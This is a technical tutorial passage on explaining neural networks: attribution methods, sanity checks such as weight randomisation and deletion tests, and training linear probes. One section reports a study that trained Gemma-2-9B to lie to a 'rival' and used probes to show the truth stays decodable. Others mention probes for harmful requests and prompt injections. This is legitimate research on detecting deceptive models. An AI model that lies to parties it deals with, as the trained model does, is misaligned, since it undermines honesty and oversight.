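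To explain a whole response, the analyst can use its log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. After altering the prompt, the analyst re-scores the original response instead of generating a new one, because the model might express the same content in different words.

Contrastive targets are useful because a token's logit depends partly on grammar. To find out why a model wrote "Paris" rather than "Lyon" after "The capital of France is", the analyst computes attributions for the difference between the two logits. Words that merely make a city name likely raise both logits, so their effects largely cancel. Nguyen credits Yin and Neubig with showing in 2022 that such contrasts yield more interpretable attributions than explaining a token alone.

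### Sentences, retrieved passages and prompt fields

Many systems retrieve documents and place them in the prompt, and users want to know which passage an answer came from. Removal methods can treat each passage as a feature. ContextCite, a 2024 method, scores passages this way, using the probability of the whole response. Redundancy causes the same problem as in the toy network. Suppose two passages contain the answer, and the response has a log-probability of −2 with either or both present and −8 with neither. Removing one passage at a time gives each a score of 0, so a system that cites only passages with a positive score would cite nothing. Shapley values give each passage a score of 3.

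Larger units also make exact calculation feasible. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) studied anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it. The study divided each prompt into four fields, one of which held the anchor number, and scored 101 candidate answers under all 16 combinations of fields. It used Banzhaf values, which weight every combination equally, unlike Shapley values, which weight combinations by size. Banzhaf values lack completeness, meaning that they need not sum to the total change in output. For example, if an output is 1 when any of three inputs is on and 0 otherwise, each input's Banzhaf value is 1/4, for a total of 3/4, while the Shapley values are 1/3 each and sum to 1.

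Across six small models, a higher anchor usually raised the average answer, but the anchor field's attribution did not always move in the same direction. The attributions are hard to interpret partly because deleting the anchor leaves a broken sentence, such as "The roulette wheel landed on ." Every comparison includes the model's score for a sentence like this, which may reflect the bad grammar as much as the missing number.

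When a model is available only through an API that returns text, the analyst has neither gradients nor probabilities. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a substitute. One network learns to score how well prompts and responses from the target model fit together. A second network learns to select prompt sentences so that those it picks fit the chosen response sentences well and those it leaves out fit them badly. Once trained, the substitute needs no further queries to the target model. They use sentences rather than tokens because a single token has little meaning outside its context.

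This is convenient, but the explanation describes the substitute rather than the target model. A prompt sentence on the same subject as the response could score highly even if the target model ignored it. Rezaee and colleagues try to prevent this by training on mismatched pairs, and they present their results as observational rather than causal. If the budget allows, deleting the highlighted sentence and querying the target model again directly tests whether the sentence affected the response.

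### Attention weights as a substitute

Transformers already compute attention weights, which makes them convenient to display as an explanation. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention is not explanation, because they could often find very different weights that left a model's prediction nearly unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this was too strong, because the alternative weights had been chosen separately for each example and a trained model might never produce them. They argued that attention can provide one plausible explanation without being the only one, and that researchers should test whether the model could plausibly have used the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace's result rules out the claim that "the model answered this way because it attended to that word", but it doesn't show that the weights are uninformative.

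A simpler problem with attention weights is that each one is only a multiplier, so its effect depends on the vector it multiplies. If one token has a weight of 0.9 and its vector would add 0.1 to the logit, it contributes 0.09. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector worth 5 contributes 0.5, over five times as much. The residual stream also carries each token's own information past every attention layer. Attention rollout roughly accounts for this second route, but it still ignores the vectors. It averages each layer's attention matrix with an identity matrix, which represents information staying where it is, and multiplies the results across layers.

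For models that take images and text, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, multiply each attention weight by the vector it applies to, convert the product into its effect on the logit of the generated token, and add up the effects over all layers. The model has already computed these quantities, so the heatmap needs no extra forward or backward pass. It shows only each image region's direct effect on the logit, not any effect through later layers. Gong and colleagues accept that it may be less faithful than slower methods.

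They compared methods on 1,000 captioned photographs by deleting the 30% of pixels that each method ranked highest, then measuring how well the model's original response still fitted the image. The intact image scores 100 and a blank one 0, so a lower score means the method found pixels that mattered more. Grad-CAM scored 78.3, raw attention 73.5, attention rollout 58.5, AttnLRP 52.9 and their own method 50.3. When they instead added the top 30% of pixels to a blank image, where a higher score is better, AttnLRP scored 45.7, their method 45.2 and raw attention only 16.0.

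## Checking an input attribution before relying on it

The four checks on an attribution are randomising the model's weights, shifting its inputs, deleting the highest-ranked pixels, as Gong and colleagues did, and comparing methods. The first two take little effort for anyone who has the weights, and they are worth running first because a failure either rules out the method or exposes a setting to fix. Deletion needs only the model's outputs, so someone working through an API has to start there. Comparing methods comes last because agreement between methods that failed the earlier checks is weak evidence.

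### Randomise the weights

A map that explains what a model has learned should change when the learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test of this. The analyst computes a map for the trained network, then replaces the weights with random values one layer at a time, starting from the output layer, until nothing learned remains. After each layer is randomised, the analyst computes the map again and measures how closely it matches the original. The method fails the test if the map stays the same.

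On image classifiers, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, gave almost the same map for a fully random network as for the trained one. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together, did too. Guided Backpropagation's crisp maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

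When Adebayo and colleagues randomised many of a model's layers, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird. Yet the rank correlation between the signed maps from the original and randomised models fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, so the picture remains visible whatever the weights are. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8. A trained linear model gives them weights of 0.5, −1, 2 and 1, and a randomised one gives them 1, −0.3, −1.5 and 0.7. Gradient times input is (0, 0, 1.8, 0.8) for the trained model and (0, 0, −1.35, 0.56) for the randomised one. In absolute values, both maps rank the third pixel first and the fourth second, so their rank correlation is 1. With the signs kept, it is −0.33. Anyone running the test should therefore compute the rank correlation both with and without signs, and not judge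 the maps by eye.

Adebayo and colleagues ran a second test, in which they trained a network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network could only memorise the labels, so a map that explains the link between images and labels should look different from the map for a network trained on the true labels. Gradient maps did look different, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

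Later work found that whether a method passes depends on how the analyst sets up the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these tasks, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed: they highlighted the object that determined the label and gave different maps for a random network. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that leaves the gradients unmodified on the backward pass responded to randomisation, but the results also varied with how the random weights were drawn.

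Passing means little in any case, because a map of pure noise is different every time and would also pass. If an analyst has the resources to train the extra networks, the two-object design is more informative, since it also shows whether the map highlights the right object.

### Shift the input and cancel the shift

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested whether attributions change when the inputs are encoded differently but the network computes the same thing. They added a constant vector m to every input and changed the first layer's constant term from b to b − w·m, where w is the layer's weights. The two changes cancel, so every later activation, output and gradient stays the same, and an attribution method fails the test if its attribution changes.

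For example, suppose a new version of the toy network encodes "off" as −1 and "on" as 0, and h1 becomes 1 − ReLU(−1 − x1 − x2) so that the outputs stay the same. The input with everything on was (1, 1, 1) and is now (0, 0, 0). Before the change, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gave it attributions of 1, 1 and 0. Now the input equals the baseline, so all three attributions are 0, although the network still outputs 2. With (−1, −1, −1) as the baseline, the attributions are 1, 1 and 0 again.

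Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern on handwritten digits, with pixels running from 0 to 1 in one network and from −1 to 0 in the other. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed, while gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline failed. Integrated Gradients passed with a black image as its baseline, because that image took the lowest pixel value in the shifted data and so moved with the shift. It failed when the shift was a checkerboard pattern, which a uniformly black image cannot match. The researchers also built a shift from a hand-drawn cat to make the cat appear in the gradient-times-input map of a digit.

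A simple fix for Integrated Gradients is to pass the baseline through the same preprocessing as the input. The same vector is then added to both, and the attribution cannot change because the formula uses only the difference between them. Passing this check is not enough on its own. Guided Backpropagation passes because its attributions correctly stay the same under the shift, but they also stayed the same when the network lost everything it had learned.

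### Delete or insert the top-ranked features

Deletion and insertion tests check whether the highest-ranked features matter most to the output, which the two earlier checks don't. A deletion test removes features in order of rank, highest first, and records the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds features in the same order, so a good ranking should make the output rise quickly.

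For the toy network at (1, 1, 1), Integrated Gradients ranks x1 and x2 tied for first and x3 last. The table compares this ranking with a bad one that puts x3 first.

| Features deleted or inserted | Delete x1, x2, x3 | Delete x3, x1, x2 | Insert x1, x2, x3 | Insert x3, x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Deleting only the top feature leaves y at 2 under both rankings, so an analyst who stopped there would conclude that the good ranking had failed and could not distinguish it from the bad one. Deleting the top two features reduces y to 0 under the good ranking but leaves it at 2 under the bad one. Insertion distinguishes the rankings after one feature but not after two. Testing a single deletion size can therefore give a wrong verdict for reasons unrelated to the attribution, and the remedy is to report the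 whole curve.

When a real network is given a photograph with most of its pixels replaced by grey, its output may fall because the image is unlike anything in the training data, not because the deleted pixels mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, an image classifier's accuracy dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images degraded in the same way reached 63.53%, so only about 13 of the 76 lost points reflected information that was no longer in the images.

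### Retrain after deleting

Hooker and colleagues addressed this by retraining the network each time, a procedure they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method under test, replace the top fraction with the average colour, train new networks from scratch on the modified images and measure their accuracy. A better attribution method causes a larger drop in accuracy. They used 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, which is more computation than most users can manage.

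Gradients, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and ordinary SmoothGrad all did worse than deleting pixels at random. SmoothGrad with squared gradients, and a variant that takes the variance of the noisy gradients, did far better than random. Without retraining, the basic methods had appeared to work.

Retraining also means testing a different network from the one the attribution explained. Suppose the toy network's training data contains only (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). If we delete x1 and x2 from the data and retrain, the new network uses x3 and performs perfectly. ROAR would then rate x1 and x2 as unimportant, even though they were the only inputs the original network used. Hooker and colleagues accept this limit. They treat a drop in accuracy as good evidence that the deleted pixels were informative to the original model. They treat the absence of a drop as ambiguous, because it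 could mean that the ranking was poor or that the inputs were redundant.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and a related metric, ROAD, are persistently biased towards blurry attributions. This may partly explain why the squared version of SmoothGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tended to remove whole objects while the basic methods removed scattered pixels. A new network can probably guess a scattered pixel from its neighbours, but not a missing object. ROAR is best suited to comparing methods in general and is a poor way to check one map of one model.

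### Deletion tests on language models

Deleting words, like deleting pixels, can produce an unnatural input, such as a film review that reads only "gorgeous seductive". In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested how much the verdict on an attribution depends on the way words are removed. Using seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters and four English classification tasks, they kept only the 20% of tokens that an attribution ranked highest and either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They repeated this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size and counted how often the attribution's tokens preserved the prediction better than a random set did, which they call the win rate.

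In their illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment and an empty input a score of 0.50. When every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" is deleted, the score is 0.72. This preserves (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the signal and is higher than the score for 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. If random words replace the deleted words, the score is 0.61, the preserved share is 39% and the win rate is 68%.

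Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as evidence for an explanation. They tested attention weights as the attribution on 28 combinations of model and task, and in five of them changing the removal method moved the win rate across that threshold. For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, it was 77.3% and 77.5%, and the two results together are much stronger evidence than either alone. The win rate also depended on how many tokens they kept. For attention in GPT-2 on German text, it was 47% when they kept a tenth of the tokens and 67% when they kept half.

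Comparing the attribution with random sets proved as important as using a second removal method. In 18 of 56 deletion tests of attention and gradients, the attribution did worse than random tokens. Nine of those had win rates between 45% and 50%, so they are better described as no better than random, but the other nine were clearly worse. Raw scores can completely hide this. When Basu and Chakraborty applied the method to the reasoning steps that larger models write out, removing the supposedly important steps gave Llama-70B a near-perfect score of 0.95 on one set of questions. But those steps beat randomly chosen steps only 19% of the time, because removing almost any step did similar damage.

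A comparison can also favour a method merely because its scores are higher, as Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Some tests avoid a sharp cut-off by keeping each token with a probability equal to its attribution score. A method with higher scores overall then keeps more of the text, and so preserves the output better. Suppose one method scores three tokens 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. Both rank the tokens in the same order, but the test keeps 1.5 tokens on average for the first method and 1.07 for the second. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to whatever power gives the same average. In this example, squaring the first method's scores gives exactly the second's, so the two methods then perform equally on the test.

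Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose changing the model rather than the test. They call an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effects of interventions and the model was trained to handle the altered inputs those interventions create. Their model, Steerling-8B, is trained to fill in randomly masked tokens, so masked tokens already appear in its training inputs and provide a natural baseline for attribution. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

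This deals with strange inputs but not with redundant ones. Steerling-8B computes input attribution by occlusion, measuring the drop in the logit when one token is masked. In the toy network, occlusion assigns zero to both x1 and x2, however familiar the masked input is. The proposal also requires control over training, whereas F-Fidelity, a 2025 method, only requires fine-tuning an existing model on altered inputs before testing. Basu and Chakraborty object that an auditor wants to know about the model as deployed, and the same objection applies to ROAR.

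### Compare methods, baselines and retrained models

Once a method has passed these checks, the analyst should see whether a second method or baseline gives the same result. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use such tools at work, and 21 had often met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Most cared about whether explanations agreed on the top features, their order and their signs, and not about differences in the raw values, which methods define differently.

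Krishna and colleagues defined measures of agreement between explanations that are easy to compute by hand. Suppose one method explains a loan decision by income (+), debt (−) and age (+), in that order, and another by debt (+), income (+) and postcode (−). Two of the top three features are shared, so feature agreement is 2/3. No feature holds the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0. Only income is shared with the same sign, so sign agreement is 1/3. To compare whole rankings, they use rank correlation. Sarpong and Commey report that the median correlation across the six methods and four tasks in Krishna and colleagues' study was below 0.5. Krishna and colleagues also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the data scientists used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

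A better response is to find out what the methods measure. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients, for instance, disagree about the toy network only because they measure different things. If two methods disagree even though they share a target, a unit and a baseline, the analyst should choose between them based on the question they need answered. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because related methods share faults. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input would both show the outline of the bird even in a random network. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explanation methods agree. This may be convenient for the models' users, but agreement produced by training can't be used as independent confirmation.

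Retraining the model can change the ranking too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. If two features are nearly identical, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first, and another run may produce an equally accurate model that relies mainly on the second. A faithful ranking will change between these runs, a stable ranking will be wrong about one of the models, and a ranking that declares a tie is incomplete. This instability doesn't matter to someone auditing a single deployed model, but a scientist who wants to conclude that a gene or a symptom is important should repeat the attribution on several retrained models.

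### What an attribution cannot settle

People often use attributions to predict how a model's output would change if a feature changed, such as whether a higher income would help a loan applicant or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proved that a large class of methods can do no better than chance at such questions. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

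The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with a simple piecewise-linear function outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose a user has to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, using only the attribution. Sensitivity is the chance of deciding correctly when one hypothesis is true, and specificity is the chance when the other is true, each taken for the model that makes it lowest. Under the assumptions, specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, so no rule based on the attribution can have a higher total than a coin toss, which gives 0.5 for each.

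Two models with a single input feature can have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises from 0 to 1.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at x = 1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both models. But raising x slightly from 1 increases the output of A and decreases the output of B. This can happen because the attribution depends on the distant baseline. A rich model class always contains a model whose behaviour far from the input gives it the same attribution, even though it behaves in the opposite way near the input.

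The theorem limits what a user can infer from complete and linear attribution methods. It does not show that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, as Sarpong and Commey describe it, since complete and linear methods exist. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets and comparing attributions with the actual effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were near chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images every method was near chance, although each feature was a single pixel, and few users would ask about a small change to one pixel.

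The same work also offers an alternative to attribution: if the question is narrow enough, the user can change the feature and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues give a guarantee for questions like the watermark one, where the user wants to know whether any change to a feature within a range δ moves the output by at least ε. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, a change of size ε at one value means the output also changes at nearby values, over a stretch of the range. Trying n random values never raises a false alarm and detects the effect with probability of at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. If the stretch covers a tenth of the range, 22 tries find it with probability 1 − 0.9²² = 0.90. The number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, and their example with ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs. An attribution can still help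 the user choose which features to test first, as long as the conclusion comes from the direct test.

### Test the finding against a null hypothesis

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" regions with a standard analysis. They had run a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for this, so some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability research has the same weakness. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 film-review sentences through a language model with random weights and still found activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. A standard correction would remove that result. Effects that are well above chance but no larger than those in a random network are harder to deal with.

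Their remedy is to state a null hypothesis, which describes how the finding could arise without the claimed mechanism, and to repeat the whole analysis under that hypothesis. Suppose an analyst claims that training taught a classifier to rely on emotional words, because they receive 30% of the attribution. The analyst repeats the analysis on 20 copies of the network with random weights and counts the copies in which emotional words receive at least 30%. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme under the null hypothesis, is (1 + that count)/(20 + 1). It is 1/21 = 0.048 if no copy reaches 30%, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and 2/21 = 0.095 if one does.

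This turns the weight-randomisation check into a test of a particular finding. The comparison in ICE instead keeps the model fixed and randomises the tokens. A gradient map of a random network may describe that network accurately, so the map could beat random tokens without providing any evidence about training. Other null hypotheses suit other claims. Randomising a single block of layers tests whether the finding depends on what that block learned, and a partly trained copy of the network helps show when the effect appeared. Several of these tests need no more than one forward pass.

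Even after a null hypothesis is rejected, other explanations may still be possible. Méloux and colleagues regard this as the deeper problem, and call an explanation non-identifiable when incompatible alternatives fit the evidence equally well. Comparisons with random networks, however many, can't distinguish the toy network from one that computes 2 × x1, because x1 can get the same attribution in both at (1, 0, 1). Running both on (0, 1, 0) does distinguish them, because the toy network outputs 2 and the other outputs 0. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses, so the requirement applies once someone presents an attribution as a finding.

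### What to report

A study or audit that relies on an input attribution should give:

- the output explained, the unit, the baseline, and the method's own settings, such as the number of steps or the noise level
- any step between the raw values and the picture, including dropped signs and capped extremes
- the similarity between maps before and after randomising the weights, with and without signs, and how the analyst drew the random weights
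- confirmation that the baseline went through the same preprocessing as the input
- deletion and insertion results at several sizes, for at least two ways of removing features, next to random sets of the same size
- the top features under a second method and a second baseline, including any that conflict
- for a claim about what the model learned, the null hypothesis and the number of random draws
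- the conclusion in the form of a prediction about the model's output, and what happened when someone ran the model to test it

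## Training a probe to find what a layer encodes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a layer's activations to study what the network has computed by that point, which input attributions can't show. Building one takes six steps: defining the property and its labels, collecting contrasting examples, choosing a layer and token position, pooling the activations if several tokens matter, fitting the classifier, and testing it on data from a different source. Success shows only that the property can be decoded from the activations. Stronger claims require causal tests or control tasks, which check what the probe could learn from arbitrary labels.

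### Labels and contrasting examples

The labels have to separate the property from what usually accompanies it. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the model should give are identical, so a probe trained only on those trials could learn either one.

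Jayabahu trained the language model Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial. A "truth" probe fitted on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect and 0.006 means the probe ranked almost every pair backwards. The truth was clearly still decodable from the model's activations, because a probe fitted on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

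Contrasting examples should differ in the property and little else. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) does this by pairing simple statements about cities and countries with their negations. The city and country belong together in a true statement such as "The city of Paris is in France", but not in a true negation such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 for true and −1 for false, and the second is +2 if the city and country belong together and −2 if not. True affirmative statements are at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2). A probe that uses the difference between them has the direction (2, 4). It gives a true negation, at (1, −2), a score of 2 − 8 = −6, and a false negation, at (−1, 2), a score of +6, so it gets every negation wrong. If the training data contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements,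 the true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the direction becomes (2, 0), which classifies all four kinds of statement correctly.

Real models behave much like this. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements in the 32-layer model Llama-3.1-8B. The probes were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4, but their AUROC on negations was close to 0 at layers 4 to 10. They handled negations well only from the middle layers on.

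### Layer, token position and pooling

In most language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can draw on the whole input. Probes are therefore usually trained on that activation, though the result can depend on what the last token is. Marks and Tegmark used the full stop at the end of each statement. At the last word, activations sometimes clustered by the word itself, so statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether or not they were true.

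If the property might appear anywhere in a long text, the analyst can pool over tokens. Suppose a probe scores four tokens 0.2, 3.0, 0.1 and 0.3:

- The last token gives 0.3 and misses the signal.
- The mean is 0.9. For a linear probe, averaging the activations first gives the same result as averaging the scores. The mean is stable, but a long text can dilute a brief signal.
- The maximum is 3.0. It catches a brief signal, but a single false alarm is enough to mislead it, and longer texts give more chances for one.
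- Learned attention takes a weighted average, with weights softmax(q·hₜ), where hₜ is the activation at token t and q is a vector fitted along with the classifier. If q·hₜ is 2 for the second token and 0 for the others, the weights are 0.71 and three times 0.10, and the pooled score is 2.2. This needs enough data to fit q as well.

Probes with learned attention can transfer to new data. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained such probes on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and applied them to the harder GPQA-Diamond. The probes were 67.8% accurate for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS, compared with 25% for guessing.

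The best layer depends on the property. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of simple facts became decodable in early to middle layers, and the truth of sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" in much later ones. A probe on an early layer can also do very well on the training task and fail elsewhere, as the negations showed. It is therefore best to train a probe at every layer and report all the results. An analyst who needs a single layer can choose it using only the training data, or fix it in advance. Alpman and Altun (2026) fixed theirs at 60% of the model's depth in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*.

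### Fitting the classifier

Logistic regression gives an activation h the probability p = σ(w·h + b) of being positive, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Fitting chooses the weights w and the offset b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C × Σ −log(probability given to the correct label)

A score of 2 gives p = 0.88, so the penalty for that example is 0.13 if it is positive and 2.13 if it is negative. The first term, the regularisation, keeps the weights small, and a smaller C makes it stronger. Analysts usually standardise each coordinate first, subtracting its training mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that coordinates with large values don't dominate.

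The difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation. With μ₊ and μ₋ as the average activations of the positive and negative examples:

w = μ₊ − μ₋, threshold = w·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2

Suppose the positives average (3, 1) and the negatives (1, 0). The direction is (2, 1). The midpoint between the averages is (2, 0.5), which scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5, so 4.5 is the threshold. A new activation (3, 0) scores 6, so the probe classifies it as positive.

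This ignores how widely each coordinate varies within a class. Suppose the variance is 4 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second, and the two are uncorrelated. The class averages are then one standard deviation apart in the first coordinate and two in the second. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this by multiplying the direction by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which here divides each coordinate by its variance. The direction becomes (0.5, 4) and the threshold 3. The activation (3, 0) now scores 1.5, so its classification changes to negative.

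On data like the training data, the corrected version is usually more accurate. Logistic regression makes a similar correction implicitly, but with very strong regularisation (tiny C) it reduces to the difference of means. The weights then stay near zero, so every probability stays near ½. As a result, training adds each positive example's activation to w and subtracts each negative example's, all with nearly equal weight, so with balanced classes w points along μ₊ − μ₋.

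The correction can make a probe perform worse when the data or the model changes, because it relies on fine details of the training activations. Alpman and Altun tested this by training probes on one language model and applying them to another, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often draw popular misconceptions. A probe with nearly the full correction had an AUROC of 0.90 on the original model and 0.65 on the other, while the difference of means scored 0.87 and 0.82. They also found that choosing C by cross-validation on the original model made the regularisation too weak for transfer.

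Logistic regression is therefore the better choice when there are plenty of examples and the probe will run on similar data. The difference of means is safer when examples are few or the model changes. It is also better for intervening on the model, since Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means directions had more effect on the model's outputs. But logistic regression sometimes transfers better. When Alpman and Altun trained probes on one collection of prompt injections (instructions hidden in a model's input) and tested them on another, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.78 for the difference of means.

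### Testing on new data, and four common faults

A held-out part of the same dataset shares that dataset's quirks, so the final test should use data that other people collected in another way. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, by Tsatsos (2026), is a good example. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests using XSTest, whose 450 prompts use the same alarming words in both classes, as in the safe "How can I kill a Python process?" and the unsafe "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos then tested the probes on OR-Bench, a separate benchmark of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. AUROC fell from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84. Thresholds transferred even less well. One that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19–34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

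Four faults in the data or the split can make a probe look better than it is:

- **The wording gives away the label.** The check is to train a classifier on the text alone. On XSTest, Tsatsos's best text classifier scored 0.73, well below the probes. On OR-Bench it scored 0.64, and the Llama-3.1-8B probe beat it by only 0.03.
- **The same template appears in training and test data.** A random split can put near-twins on both sides. Tsatsos instead grouped each type of safe prompt with its unsafe counterpart and held out whole groups.
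- **There are too few examples for the dimension.** In d dimensions, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of up to d + 1 examples, including random labels. With 400 examples and activations of 4,096 numbers, perfect training accuracy means nothing. The direction may be unstable too. Alpman and Altun fitted probes on separate halves of their data, with 54 to 150 examples in each. With weak regularisation the two directions were almost perpendicular, with cosines below 0.2, whereas difference-of-means directions had cosines of 0.78 to 0.97.
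- **The analyst picks the best layer on the test set.** Suppose no layer contains the property and the test set has 100 balanced examples. Each layer's accuracy is then 50%, give or take 5 points. The best of 32 independent results would average about 60%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but choosing the layer on separate data avoids it entirely.

### Why linear probes are the default

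Linear probes are simple, so when one succeeds, there is less reason to suspect that it computed the property itself instead of finding it in the layer's activations. They also resemble the first step of a typical layer, which multiplies its input by weights, so a later layer can extract a linearly decodable property in one step.

A further reason is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction φ in activation space. The projection φ·h then measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation h, and adding φ to h should change the network's behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all concepts work this way and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. They cite three kinds of evidence for the weak version: the success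 of linear probes on many models and concepts, steering along single directions, and the directions found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They also cite evidence against the strong version, including features spread over several interacting subspaces and algorithms that depend on nonlinear transformations. They treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

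Even when a property is linearly decodable, its direction may differ between datasets. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truthfulness probes trained on one task often failed on others, and that their directions were close to perpendicular. Marks and Tegmark had found much better transfer, but between sets of short, unambiguous statements. Researchers should label a "truth direction" with the dataset it came from until someone has tested it on others.

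### How class information changes with depth

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) measured how easily a linear classifier could recover an image's class at different depths of a network. They took ResNet-50, trained on the ImageNet photographs, and fitted a separate probe at the input and after each of 16 blocks of layers. To keep the probes small, they averaged each channel over the whole image. The error on held-out images fell at almost every step, from 99% at the input to 94% after the first block, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last.

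Each layer changes the form of the information about the class without adding to it, because no layer can contain more information about the image than its input does. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file as raw code. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person can recognise the lion only in the photograph. A linear probe measures how accessible a property is to a linear classifier, so low accuracy doesn't show that the information is missing.

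Later blocks have more channels, which gives the probe more inputs and could explain part of the improvement. But the error still fell from 77% to 51% across blocks 8 to 13, which all have 1,024 channels.

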